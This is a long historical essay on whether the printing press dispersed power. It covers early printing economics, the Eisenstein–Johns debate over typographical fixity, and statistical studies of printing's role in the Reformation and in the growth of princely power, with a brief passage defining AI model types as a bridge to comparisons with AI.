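# The printing press as a decentralizing technology and its lessons for AI

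## How printing spread in Europe and what "decentralizing" means

Printing with movable metal type began in Europe around 1450 in the German city of Mainz, where the goldsmith Johannes Gutenberg worked out how to cast letters in quantity and print whole books from them. Fifty years later, about two hundred European cities had a press, and a book cost perhaps a third of what it had before. The press is known as a decentralizing technology because writers have often credited it with taking control of knowledge away from church and crown. That claim is hard to assess because "decentralizing" can mean several things, and because few people could afford to run an early press.

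### From copying to printing

To make type, a workman poured molten metal into a small hand-held mold, where it cooled into a short stick with a single raised letter, in mirror image, on its end. A compositor picked these letters out of a case and set them into lines and pages. Another workman dabbed the type with an oil-based ink that would cling to metal, laid a sheet of paper over it, and pulled a bar that turned a screw and pressed the paper against the type. He repeated this for every copy. Then the compositor broke up the page and returned the letters to the case for reuse. Screw presses already existed on farms, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* repeats the usual view that Gutenberg's real achievement was to combine mold, metal type, ink and press into a commercially viable system.

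A scribe spends roughly as much on the hundredth copy of a book as on the first, so he can wait for an order before buying parchment and starting to write. A printer has to pay for setting every page before he has any copies. If setting the pages costs F, and paper and presswork cost c per copy, then a run of n copies costs F + cn, or F/n + c per copy. Unlike a scribe, whose F is close to zero and whose c is very large, a printer has a large F and a small c. His cost per copy therefore falls as the run gets longer, and he is always tempted to print more than he can sell.

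The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein gives an example from Florence. In 1483 the Ripoli press charged three florins to print 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato's dialogues, while a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy. Our World in Data calculates this as a 341-fold fall in the cost per copy. At those prices, printing was cheaper for anyone who needed at least four copies. The price readers paid fell far less, because it also had to cover paper, equipment, transport and unsold copies.

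Printing is much older in East Asia. Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum* dates Chinese woodblock printing to the seventh century and the first movable type, made by Bi Sheng in China, to the eleventh. Korean printers used metal type for a Buddhist text, the *Jikji*, in 1377. But Lin (2013) stresses how much the technology and economics of woodblocks differed from those of metal type. A carved block holds a whole page and can be stored, so its owner can print fifty copies now and fifty more when someone asks for them. A European printer needed to reuse his type for other pages, so he had to estimate demand for a book at the start and buy paper for the entire run.

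The equipment was also so expensive that most printers needed a backer. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, calculates from bequests that for a printer who could not cast his own type, a full set cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Few could cast their own, because the right mixture of lead, tin and antimony was a trade secret, and the first known printed instructions for casting type appeared only in 1540.

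### Gutenberg's debts

Johann Fust financed Gutenberg's Latin Bible, a book of 643 large leaves that led to a lawsuit between them. Paul Needham and Eric White, in the University of Oxford's *The Gutenberg Bible*, estimate that the edition had at least 120 copies on paper and perhaps 40 on vellum (prepared calfskin). Each sheet was folded once to make two leaves, so a copy took about 320 sheets, and 120 paper copies took nearly 39,000. Partway through, the printers decided to enlarge the edition and had to set and print the opening sections again. According to a notary's summary from November 1455, Fust sued for repayment of very large loans for paper, vellum, ink and equipment. Gutenberg replied that most of the money was an investment in their joint business, but he lost the workshop to Fust.

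The historian Ada Palmer gives a different account in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*. In her telling, Gutenberg printed 300 Bibles, sold seven in a small landlocked town where only priests could lawfully read them, and went bankrupt with 293 left. The bank that seized his press then failed too, and so did his apprentices. The story illustrates the risk, but its figures conflict with a letter of March 1455, which Rylands Collections (2025) reproduces. Aeneas Silvius Piccolomini, later Pope Pius II, wrote it after seeing sheets of the Bible in Frankfurt. Witnesses had told him there were 158 copies, or 180. He doubted that he could get one for his friend in Rome, because he had heard that all of them had buyers before the printing was finished. Fust's side of the business does not look like a failure either. He and his partner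 Peter Schoeffer published lavish psalters in 1457 and 1459, and Schoeffer was still printing in Mainz in the 1480s.

Gutenberg's business failed even though his Bible probably sold. He had to pay for paper, vellum and wages long before sales could cover them, and his creditor demanded repayment in the meantime.

Unsold stock more likely explains the troubles of Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, the two Germans who brought printing to Italy in 1465. By 1472 they had printed 37 editions, mostly in runs of 275 or 300, for a total of more than 10,000 copies. Many were of Cicero, Augustine and other Latin authors. That year, short of money, they asked the pope for support. They printed the petition in one of their own books, along with a list of everything they had published, according to Bridwell Library's *N. de Lyra, Postillae, 1472*.

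According to Palmer, printers lacked a way to reach a few buyers in each of many places. Venice helped because a printer there could give ten copies to each of thirty ship captains bound for different cities. Book fairs also helped, because a printer could bring a thousand copies of one title, trade with his rivals, and go home with a few copies each of several hundred titles. Print runs grew. A census of documented runs by CERL, a consortium of European research libraries, lists 158 copies for Gutenberg's Bible and 2,300 for a book of church law that a Venetian firm printed in 1491. Palmer says printers began making money in the 1490s. That seems late, at least for Venice, where Primary Sources on Copyright counts at least fifty printers by name between 1469 and 1480.

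Printers could also lower the risk by changing what they printed. The Ripoli press printed prayers 1,000 at a time, which tied up little paper. Zhao, an economic historian who has studied the output of individual firms, argues that this change in what was printed mattered more than cheaper copies of medieval books. Printing made it profitable to produce short, simple texts for poorer and less educated readers, which had never been worth copying by hand.

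### Presses, books and prices

Dittmar counts 205 cities that had a press at some time between 1450 and 1500, about one in nine of the historic cities in his data. Italy had 56 of them, Germany 40, France 39 and England 3. Nearly all the men who set up the presses were German, and most had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle or from someone who had. Printing was a new occupation that fell outside the guild rules, and Dittmar finds no serious legal barrier to entry in these decades. Yet 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500, which shows how much depended on finding money and a skilled printer.

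Transport costs helped spread printing across more cities, because reprinting a book in a second city was often cheaper than shipping it there. Books were heavy, and damp could ruin them. Shipping and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost thirty days' wages for a skilled craftsman.

The standard estimates of book output come from Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*. They estimate that Western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. For printed books, they counted editions in library catalogs and multiplied by an assumed print run, which rises from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500. These runs look cautious compared with those in the CERL census, and Buringh and Van Zanden treat their totals as lower bounds. For the period before 1501, Bibliopolis' *The survival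 chance of books* gives 28,000 to 29,000 editions and 17 million copies. Fourie, using another paper that Van Zanden co-wrote, gives about 20 million for the first half-century of printing and almost 200 million for the century after it. The exact numbers are uncertain, especially for manuscripts, where the estimates depend on heavy corrections for what has survived, but no plausible error would erase an increase this large. Buringh and Van Zanden also find that book production had been growing by an average of around one percent a year over thirteen centuries, with universities and lay readers providing much of the later medieval demand, so Gutenberg was selling into an existing market.

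Book prices are harder to measure because few records of manuscript prices survive. The English series that many authors use has only 32 price quotations from before 1450. Using that series and a Dutch one, Dittmar reports that the real price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, then declined only modestly over the next three centuries. He and Skipper Seabold later collected new data, and in an LSE Business Review article they describe a steadier fall of 2.4 percent a year for over a hundred years, or 1.7 percent after adjusting for changes in the books themselves. A fall of 2.4 percent a year comes to about 70 percent over the first fifty years, so the two estimates are similar for the fifteenth century but differ on how long the fall lasted.

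Cheap books depended on competition between printers as well as on the press itself. When one more printing firm entered a city, book prices there dropped by 25 percent. Many cities had only one printer, and readers there benefited less from the new technology than readers in a city with three.

### Four things that can spread

*Decentralization of access* means that more people can obtain and read texts, or use a tool. VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change* quotes Werner Rolewinck, who marveled in 1474 that works once available to very few students, in Paris or another great university town, were now scattered among all nations. He exaggerated, since 72 percent of the books printed before 1501 were in Latin.

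*Decentralization of production* means more people or firms can make and publish texts, or build the tool itself. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar tracks more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities between 1454 and 1600.

*Decentralization of authority* means fewer people defer to one institution about what is true, as when Protestants trusted their own reading of the Bible over the pope's rulings. *Decentralization of political power* means the ability to make and enforce rules passes from one body to many. During the Reformation, for example, city councils wrote their own laws on schooling and poor relief, which the Church had largely run.

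These can change independently, and in the first decades of printing they often did. Indulgences, certificates in which the Church remitted punishment for sin in return for money, were among the first things printed in Mainz. They put printed text in more people's hands, but the institution that gained was the Church. Princeton University Library's *The Beginning of Printing in Mainz* notes that for thousands of people one of these forms would have been their first sight of printed text, and that the indulgence campaign's officials controlled the type and ordered more copies as sales went on.

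Bishops were also good customers. Of the first 38 entries in the CERL census, all from German-speaking cities, 17 are service books for a particular diocese, printed in runs of up to 1,500 copies. Dioceses kept better records than most buyers, so this share probably overstates how much of the whole trade these books made up. If print kept copies alike, a bishop who could put the same missal on every altar had more control over worship than one who relied on scattered scribes. Eisenstein called this property of print typographical fixity, but other historians dispute it.

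Book production could become more concentrated even as access to books grew. Before Gutenberg, anyone who could write could copy a book, given time and something to write on. Afterwards, a copyist could not compete on price with a printer who had several years' wages invested in equipment and a merchant's backing. Books became far more plentiful, but making them for sale increasingly required capital.

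The same distinctions apply to AI. An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time and is expensive to train. A *hosted model* runs on its owner's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the owner can change it, refuse a customer or shut it off. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A frontier model may be hosted or open-weight, since "frontier" refers only to what the model can do. Some people compare AI with the printing press because they expect AI to disperse power, as they believe print did, and others because they expect it to concentrate power.

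## Eisenstein against Johns: did print itself change society?

Elizabeth Eisenstein thought printing changed what scholars could do with texts, and that modern science and scholarship owe a great deal to that change. Adrian Johns, a historian of science, thought early printed books were unreliable and that people had to work for generations to make them trustworthy. They disagreed mainly about typographical fixity, the power of print to preserve a text and keep its copies alike. If fixity comes with the machine, printing should have similar effects wherever it spreads, but if people have to create it, the effects depend on who does so and what they want from it.

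### Eisenstein's argument

Eisenstein had specialized in the French Revolution. In the 1960s she looked for a book on the consequences of printing and could not find one, so she spent about fifteen years writing *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968) was an early version of one of its main chapters.

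Eisenstein starts with the books a single reader could own. Printing brought different texts together on one shelf, as well as spreading copies of each text across Europe, which is the effect historians usually describe. A hard-working copyist finished about two books a year, so a scholar who needed many books had to travel to them. Once he could buy them, he could compare them at home and discover that they disagreed. For instance, printers reissued both Ptolemy's maps from the second century and world maps from the twelfth, and anyone who saw both had a reason to ask which was right.

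The French historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin had argued that printing did not speed up the adoption of new theories, because early printers mostly reissued old books. Eisenstein replied that someone has to invent a new theory before others can adopt it, and that readers with more old books to compare were better placed to do so. She did not think the results were always enlightening. Before 1500, printers issued fifteen editions of mystical writings that readers credited to an ancient Egyptian sage, Hermes Trismegistus. A scholar showed only in the seventeenth century that the collection dated from the third century AD.

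Readers in different cities could also discuss the same page. Eisenstein concedes that early printed copies were never perfectly alike, but she thinks they were alike enough to matter. Her best evidence is the errata list. Erasmus could publish a list of mistakes and expect readers everywhere to find them in their own copies. Saint Jerome could not have done so a millennium earlier, because every copyist made different mistakes. In 1631 a compositor left "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and the error went into a great many Bibles, but print could spread a scholar's correction just as widely. She thinks this uniformity mattered even more for maps, diagrams and tables than for prose.

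Eisenstein considered the preservation of texts possibly the most important effect of the press. Manuscripts wore out, burned or rotted, and each new copy added errors. The book hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of Lucretius's poem on atoms in 1417, and that manuscript has since vanished. According to Eisenstein, the future of the copy made from it was uncertain until a printer published the poem in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600. Printing also let scholars correct the latest edition of a work and publish the corrections, so the next generation could begin from there.

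Eisenstein called the printing press "an agent" of change in her title, and in the preface she warns readers not to take it for "the agent", let alone the only one. Universities, merchants and critics of the pope all existed before Gutenberg, and she wanted to explain "why many variables, long present, began to interact in new ways." She used "printing press" as shorthand for metal type, oil-based ink and the print shops that opened in many cities within about two decades, and she would have liked to name the printer himself as the agent. She also limited her claims. She wrote mainly about people who already read Latin, relied on other historians' specialized studies instead of archives, and postponed political questions for another book.

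Eisenstein's 1968 paper makes some suggestions about politics, and not all of them point toward dispersal. She thought that printing loosened Rome's hold on national churches. Kings granted local firms the privilege of printing service books for the clergy in their kingdoms, work that churchmen had once supervised. Philip II of Spain used an Antwerp printer, Christophe Plantin, to avoid paying the firm that held Rome's concession for breviaries. Changes like these moved power from the pope to several kings, but those kings' subjects might not have noticed any decentralization. Printed laws could help either rulers or their subjects. Royal edicts became harder to ignore, but English readers in the 1530s could also see, from the table at the front of a printed collection of statutes, how often earlier kings had confirmed Magna Carta.

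### How books became credible

Johns published *The Nature of the Book* in 1998 after long archival work, and much of the book concerns seventeenth-century London. He objects that Eisenstein treats fixity as inherent to printing, when printers, booksellers and readers had to create it. Williams (2004), in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*, quotes Johns's view that preservation came from "printing put to use in particular ways." Historians therefore have to explain why fixity took hold where it did and why it so often failed.

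One of Johns's examples of unreliable printing is the First Folio, the 1623 collection of Shakespeare's plays. Its spelling and punctuation are inconsistent, its page numbers contain errors, and no two copies match, according to a review in The Austin Chronicle, *The Nature of the Book*. The review also quotes Johns's figure of some six hundred typefaces, which is hard to believe because one set of type cost years of wages. Galileo published his first telescope observations in Venice in 1610, and an unauthorized edition with hasty copies of his moon drawings came out in Frankfurt the same year. *For the Maker of the Stars* (2010), an essay that draws heavily on Johns, uses this case to show that a publisher could not guarantee what readers saw. The Frankfurt edition weakened Galileo's control over his claims, but it also brought them to more people.

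In London, the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, policed the trade. A royal charter of 1557 reserved printing for its members and for people with a royal patent. A member who wanted to publish a book entered the title in the Company's register, which gave him a claim that other members would enforce, and the guild's own court settled disputes. Members could abuse the system, and Peter Cole was notorious for entering titles to block his rivals. Still, Johns argues that buyers' trust in books depended on this kind of policing. If he is right, some of the reliability that Eisenstein credits to printing came, in London, from restricting who could print.

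Natural philosophers worried about theft too. Thieves took Robert Boyle's notes, and Robert Hooke accused Isaac Newton of stealing his work. The Royal Society, London's new scientific academy, responded by borrowing the Stationers' methods. Its fellows kept a register of who had discovered what and when, according to *Johns 1998*, Whiki's reading notes on the book. They also appointed members to read new books and report back, and the other fellows often relied on these reports instead of reading the books.

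Even the history of printing was in dispute, because the crown's rights depended on it. William Prynne argued that William Caxton had brought the craft to Westminster, so it was common property rather than the king's. In the 1660s the royalist Richard Atkyns countered that an earlier king had paid to have a workman named Corsellis lured from Haarlem to Oxford, which would make printing the crown's own. Atkyns relied on a manuscript from Lambeth Palace that nobody else had seen, but according to Whiki, his story was nearly accepted as fact. Printing preserved the story but did not help readers decide whether to believe it.

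### Tycho Brahe as reader and publisher

Both historians discuss the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the greatest observer of the sky before the telescope. Eisenstein is interested in what he read. As a student in Leipzig, he had two sets of tables for predicting the positions of the planets, the thirteenth-century Alphonsine Tables and the Prutenic Tables, which Erasmus Reinhold had calculated from Copernicus's work and published in 1551. Tycho found that neither matched the planets' actual positions. The University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables* describes producing better tables as the great aim of his career. He suits Eisenstein's argument well because a teenager with two rival sets of printed tables could check both against the sky.

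Johns looks at how Tycho used his own press. By 1584 Tycho had one running at Uraniborg, his castle and observatory on the island of Hven, and when paper ran short he built a paper mill. He could print what he wanted, when he wanted, for readers he chose. According to University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe's Books*, only a few copies of his books left his hands during his lifetime, as gifts to princes, nobles and fellow scholars. Some had lavish bindings and hand-colored pictures. He printed fewer than a hundred copies of his 1598 book on instruments, according to Hemenway (2009), and a trade edition appeared only in 1602, after his death. He sent possible patrons his catalog of a thousand stars in manuscript.

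In Johns's account, Tycho could rely on the fixity of his books because he stayed out of the book trade. He controlled how they were made and gave them to people who understood the conventions of courtly gifts.

The two readings are compatible. Tycho depended on commercial printers as a student and avoided them as an author. Neither reading shows that printing was indispensable. Astronomers had used the Alphonsine Tables in manuscript long before Gutenberg, and a rich young nobleman could have paid for handwritten copies of both sets. Tables for all the planets based on Tycho's observations reached print only in 1627, when Johannes Kepler completed them. Their predictions were generally about thirty times better than those of earlier tables, though astronomers did not recognize this at once. The accuracy came from Tycho's observations and Kepler's theory, and printing made it available to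 everyone else. Tycho's own press dispersed very little and gave him nearly complete control over who could read his work.

### The exchange of 2002

In February 2002 the *American Historical Review* published Eisenstein's *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* (2002), followed by Johns's *How to Acknowledge a Revolution* (2002) and a three-page reply from Eisenstein. She called his book impressive and thought they agreed more than some reviewers had said. Her main complaint, as Williams reports it, was that Johns jumped over hundreds of years and lumped together the print shops of the fifteenth century and the industrial printing of the nineteenth. The complaint is fair, because hand-press printing was less uniform than modern factory printing, but Eisenstein was comparing it with copying by scribes.

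She also accused Johns of treating the shift from script to print as inconsequential. He denied it, calling the beginning of print culture one of the most important episodes in Western history, and said he meant his book to supplement hers. But he still thought her approach had little room for newer research on how people read, and that its shortcomings could not easily be fixed from within. In 1998 he had complained that she placed print culture outside history, as though it belonged to no particular place or time.

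Johns (2006) restated the difference in a review of a book by David McKitterick, a Cambridge librarian who had documented the many ways early printing introduced variation. Eisenstein begins with large numbers of cheap, nearly identical copies and asks what followed. Johns and other revisionists treat uniformity, quantity and accessibility as achievements that need explaining. Johns admitted that they still had no synthesis to rival hers.

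Johns refutes the strong version of fixity, in which a press automatically produces identical books that people trust. Eisenstein never quite held that version, since she had conceded in 1968 that printed copies varied. Her argument depends only on the weaker claims that they varied less than manuscripts and that printed texts were harder to lose. Variation among printed copies of Shakespeare cannot refute those claims. Someone would have to compare printed and handwritten copies of the same works and count the differences.

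But her weaker claim doesn't explain why people trusted print. In a comment on *For the Maker of the Stars*, Thony C. accepts Johns's criticism of fixity but thinks that people came to trust printed texts fairly early anyway, and that historians of science should ask why. Guild registers may be part of the answer in London, but they are probably not all of it if readers trusted print before such institutions were well established.

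### Indulgences and tax forms

Peter Stallybrass, a literary scholar, thinks the debate has focused too much on books. He points out that printers print sheets of paper, and that many of those sheets were forms, notices and other small jobs. He believes the printing revolution was even greater than Eisenstein proposed, but that it came mainly through these small jobs.

His best examples are indulgences. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 of them. In Augsburg in 1480, one printer produced 20,000 certificates of confession and another 12,000 indulgences. In 1499 and 1500, Johann Luschner printed 142,950 indulgences for the monastery of Montserrat. Printers competed fiercely for such orders, which had a guaranteed buyer.

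These jobs used little paper. The Augsburg certificates were printed four to a sheet. If Luschner's indulgences were too, his order took fewer than 36,000 sheets, which is fewer than the paper copies of Gutenberg's Bible used. But each indulgence could go to a different person, and a clerk wrote in the buyer's name and the date. This is why Stallybrass argues that the most radical effect of printing was to make people write by hand.

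Governments soon used the same method. In 1512 Parliament granted Henry VIII a tax for war against France, and Cardinal Wolsey ordered printed forms to help collect it. One that Richard Pynson printed in 1515 still survives, with instructions for assessing people in London. Blank forms let a few officials deal with thousands of people individually and in identical terms, which made central control easier for both church and state.

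Eisenstein had anticipated part of this argument. She wrote in 1968 that the Mainz indulgences deserved at least as much attention as the Bibles, and that small printing jobs suited official propagandists and bureaucrats as well as rebels. It is harder to establish how much of the trade such jobs made up. Stallybrass cites Britain's first census of production, in 1907, when books accounted for only 14 percent of the value of printed goods. That was four and a half centuries after Gutenberg, so it is weak evidence about his time. The early orders are better evidence, but people had little reason to keep old forms, so we cannot reliably estimate the share of small jobs from those that survive.

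### Causes and the dispersal of power

A single archival case can refute a general rule. The Frankfurt Galileo shows that printing did not automatically protect an author's text, and Tycho's gifts show that a man could own a press without wanting a public. Archives can also show how a result came about, such as who registered a title and who objected, but they are much less useful for judging how common it was. A bookseller whose edition sold without trouble had no reason to appear before the Stationers' court, so a historian working from its records will find many disputes. Eisenstein's evidence probably has the opposite bias, because the texts that survived are the easiest to study.

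It is harder still to say what Europe would have been like without the press. Universities and lay readership were already growing before 1450, so comparing Europe before and after Gutenberg cannot separate their effects from those of printing. Many historians of print culture have stopped trying to separate them. *Taking Print from Print Culture & Leaving the Public Sphere Behind* (2014), a post on a blog about early America, criticizes them for being timid about causes. Comparing cities that had presses with similar cities that did not is more promising, though it has its own problems.

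Eisenstein gives the most support to the idea that printing disperses power by its nature, but only for authority over what is true. Readers who can compare texts have less need of an official interpreter. Her argument doesn't extend to political power, since kings gained from some of the changes she describes. On Johns's view, the outcome depends on local institutions. Londoners could buy more books than ever while a single guild controlled most of the printing, and another city could have arranged things differently. The printed forms Stallybrass describes were most useful to organizations that already had clerks and collectors. Even the dispersal Eisenstein describes required people who had several books and the training to compare them, and in the first decades of printing most of those people were scholars who read Latin.

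## The Reformation and Ferguson's networks: what city records show

The historian Niall Ferguson argues in *The Square and the Tower* (2017) that printing opened Europe's first networked age. He uses "network" to mean people with horizontal ties and no chain of command, and "hierarchy" to mean an organization in which orders pass from the top down. In his account, networks of printers and preachers broke the Catholic Church's hold on western Europe, more than a century of religious war followed, and hierarchies regained control only from the 1790s. Ferguson applied the argument to AI in a 2026 paper.

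The Reformation is the easiest part of this story to check. Among the hundreds of cities in the German lands, some turned Protestant while their neighbors stayed Catholic, so researchers can test whether the Protestant cities had better access to print. Historians disagreed about printing's role long before anyone tested it with data. Eisenstein thought printing had helped Luther succeed where earlier dissenters failed, while Febvre and Martin called it "ridiculous" to treat the Reformation as the child of the press.

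### Cities with and without presses

The economist Jared Rubin made the first statistical test of the link between printing and the Reformation. He collected data on 756 cities in central and western Europe, recording whether each had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) reports that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper (Rubin 2012) explains the method in detail.

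A simple comparison does not show that early presses made cities more likely to become Protestant. By 1600, 30 percent of the cities with an early press were Protestant, against 35 percent of the others. But printers had gone to large cities with bishops and universities, where the Catholic Church was strong. Rubin therefore adjusted for population, bishops, universities, self-government, trade, region, and distance from both Wittenberg, where Luther taught, and Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform. After these adjustments, press cities were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points more likely in 1600. He found no difference in 1530, when Luther's pamphlets were new and should have mattered most.

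Rubin could adjust only for things he could measure, and nobody knows how many people could read in each city before Gutenberg. He therefore used distance from Mainz as an *instrumental variable*, something that affected which cities got a press but should not have affected their religion in any other way. Printing spread outward from Mainz because the first printers learned the trade there and kept parts of it secret.

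Suppose that cities near Mainz were 10 percentage points more likely to have a press than similar cities farther away, and 5 points more likely to turn Protestant. If distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing, the extra presses account for all 5 points. A press would then raise a city's chance of turning Protestant by 5/10, or 50 points. Rubin's calculation is a more elaborate version of this that includes all the earlier adjustments.

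| Year | Cities compared | Effect of a press, ordinary comparison | Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 200 | 0 points | 52 points |
| 1560 | 361 | 9 points | 44 points |
| 1600 | 316 | 11 points | 29 points |

Rubin attributes the gap between the last two columns to the Church's early use of printing. If presses clustered where resistance to Luther was strongest, an ordinary comparison would hide much of their effect. He thinks the effect shrank over the century because more cities acquired presses and because politics and the Catholic revival came to matter more.

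The weak point is the assumption that distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing. In the calculation for 1600, doubling the distance lowered a city's chance of having a press by about 13 percentage points. A 29-point effect of printing therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 4 points in the chance that a city was Protestant. If halving the distance made a city 4 points more likely to convert for some other reason, that would explain the whole result.

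Rubin's estimate would be too low if the powerful archbishop of Mainz kept nearby cities Catholic, and too high if people near Mainz already read more than people elsewhere and readers favored Luther. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop, governed itself, belonged to the Hanseatic League of trading towns, or grew unusually fast. This makes the assumption more believable, but it doesn't rule out a difference in literacy.

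The result for 1600 is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval in the 2012 version runs from about 1 to 56 points, so the true effect could be much smaller than 29 points. When Rubin tried another statistical model, the estimate for 1600 turned negative, although he could not distinguish it from zero. The estimate for 1530 is larger and more precise, but it depends entirely on the instrument. Printing probably helped the Reformation get started, but how much it still mattered by the end of the century is much less certain.

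Printing could have helped the Reformation spread. Luther's thirty publications between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies. Pamphlets usually ran to about eight pages, so they were cheap and easy to hide, and a preacher or a literate neighbor could read one aloud to people who could not read. But a busy press did not guarantee that a city would convert. In Rubin's data, Augsburg produced the most religious pamphlets in German before 1530 and still counted as Catholic that year. Cologne was one of the largest printing centers in Germany throughout the late fifteenth century and never converted.

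### Rival printers and Luther's letters

Rubin treats a city with one printer the same as a city with ten. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, asked whether competition between printers affected what they printed. They scored each text's religious content from 0 (Catholic) to 1 (Protestant) by comparing its language with that of known Catholic and Protestant authors. An earlier account of the project, Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), covers 108,000 publications from more than 100 cities. Religious printing shifted abruptly toward the Protestant end after 1517, in both Latin and German.

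Cities that had more printing firms when Luther began his protest later printed more Protestant material. Printers might have chosen cities that were already sympathetic to reform, so Dittmar and Seabold also looked at cities where a printer had died shortly before the protest. A death could break up a local cartel and let in new firms for reasons unrelated to religion. These cities also printed more Protestant material. The test would fail if whatever killed the printers, such as plague, also changed how people felt about the Church.

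Competition among printers made the most difference in cities with the least independence from feudal lords. A lord could easily pressure a single printer, but if a town had several, one was likely to risk defying him for the sake of sales. If this explanation is right, the number of people who controlled presses mattered as well as the number who could buy books.

Luther's ideas also spread through personal ties. Becker, Hsiao, Rubin and colleagues studied 300 cities in the Holy Roman Empire for *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (2020). They recorded where Luther had sent letters or traveled by the end of 1522, and which towns had sent students to Wittenberg since 1517. Of the towns with any such tie, 36 percent were Protestant by 1530, compared with 6 percent of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, including whether a town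 had a press and whether its printers had issued Luther's works, the gap was 12 percentage points.

Konstanz and Überlingen, for example, lie about eight miles apart across a lake. They were similar in size, and neither had a press in 1500. Konstanz had a bishop, but Luther had exchanged letters with people there, and five of its young men went to study in Wittenberg. One of them, Thomas Blarer, came home in 1523, joined a group of reformers and won a seat on the city council. Konstanz adopted the Reformation in 1527 and drove out its bishop. Überlingen, which had no ties to Luther, burned his books, arrested visiting Lutheran preachers and stayed Catholic.

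Becker and colleagues acknowledge that Luther did not choose his contacts at random. But some of his letters went to skeptics and opponents, which makes it less likely that he was simply writing to towns that already agreed with him. The evidence from students is harder to interpret, because a family that sent a son to Wittenberg after 1517 may already have favored Luther. Wittenberg's ordinary recruiting cannot explain the pattern, since students who arrived before 1517 made no difference to whether their home towns converted.

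The team also ran simulations. They started with Wittenberg and six nearby cities as converts and let a city convert once two of its neighbors on the trade routes had. The Reformation never spread beyond the original seven. When they added Luther's personal ties and gave each tied city a 32 percent chance of converting, the total rose to about 68 cities, the actual number in 1530. They had chosen 32 percent to produce that total, so the match proves little. A more informative result is that Luther's ties without the trade routes would have needed a success rate of 56 percent to reach that total, far above the 36 percent in the records.

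Wurpts, Corcoran and Pfaff, in *The Diffusion of Protestantism in Northern Europe*, used records of the Hanseatic League's assemblies to measure ties between its towns. They too found that a single contact was sometimes enough to spread the Reformation, while at other times towns needed encouragement from several sources. Ferguson therefore has good grounds for placing preachers alongside printers, since a town could learn from pamphlets what Luther thought but still needed someone local to persuade the council.

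### Outside Germany

Nearly all this evidence comes from the German lands. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that Luther's supporters dominated German printing in the early years and that books were crucial there. They doubt that historians can assume the same about other countries.

Italy had more cities with presses in 1500 than any other country, and it stayed Catholic. England had three such cities and became Protestant, largely because Henry VIII broke with Rome and Elizabeth I later made the Anglican Church the state church. Rubin's main estimates can't explain this contrast because his method compares cities that differed in religion within the same country or region, which excludes Italy, Spain, Portugal and England. His result is about whether a press could decide a city's religion where both outcomes were possible, and in much of Europe the ruler had already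 made that choice.

Rulers and the Church both restricted print and used it. The Church had ordered printed indulgences, service books, papal bulls and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Many controls on printing came only in response to Luther. Emperor Charles V banned his writings in 1521, and in 1559 Rome issued an Index of Forbidden Books for the whole Church. In England, the crown relied on the Stationers' Company to control printing. Censorship worked best alongside other kinds of force. According to Becker and colleagues, Antwerp, Amsterdam and Utrecht had ties to Luther, but the Habsburg authorities there let magistrates censor Lutheran texts and arrest preachers, some of whom they executed. None of the three adopted the Reformation early. Catholics also learned to write pamphlets. In Rubin's counts, Ingolstadt, a Catholic university town in Bavaria, produced the most German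 religious pamphlets between 1560 and 1600. The counts come from the Bavarian State Library, which may overrepresent local work, but Protestants clearly no longer had the medium to themselves.

### What the princes gained

Even where the Reformation succeeded, political power often became more concentrated. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, describe the change as a bargain between rulers and clergy. A medieval prince wanted the Church's endorsement, which made his rule legitimate, and gave the Church land, tax exemptions and a share of power in return. Once Protestant clergy could offer an endorsement too, rulers could get one by giving up less. Catholic rulers also got better terms, but the Catholic clergy could not concede as much without contradicting their doctrine.

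Monasteries held much of the Church's wealth, and Cantoni and colleagues traced what happened to 3,094 of them. Before 1517, the number of monasteries near a typical town was steady, both in territories that later turned Protestant and in those that stayed Catholic. By 1600, it had fallen by more than two-thirds in the Protestant territories and by much less in the Catholic ones.

Protestant theologians first proposed spending the money from the confiscated lands on pastors, schools and the poor. Some of it was spent that way, as in Saxony, where a common chest supported orphans. But the rulers of Pomerania and Württemberg rejected an agreement that would have reserved the lands for the new churches. Cantoni and colleagues found that the ruler had enriched himself substantially in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories they examined. Philip of Hesse was drawing 16,500 guilders a year from monastery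 lands by 1532. By 1565 these lands yielded 25,000 guilders, about a seventh of the state's revenue. In the small lordship of Ruppin, the ruler's share of the land rose from 21 to 39 percent over the century.

The new wealth also changed what people built and studied. Records from more than 2,000 German towns show that new construction shifted from churches toward palaces and administrative buildings, especially in Protestant territories. It did not shift similarly toward schools and hospitals, so rulers had not simply taken over the Church's charitable work. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly took secular jobs, many of them in government. Cantoni and colleagues quote the historian Henry Cohn: "Functions that had once been dispersed among several authorities became concentrated in the state."

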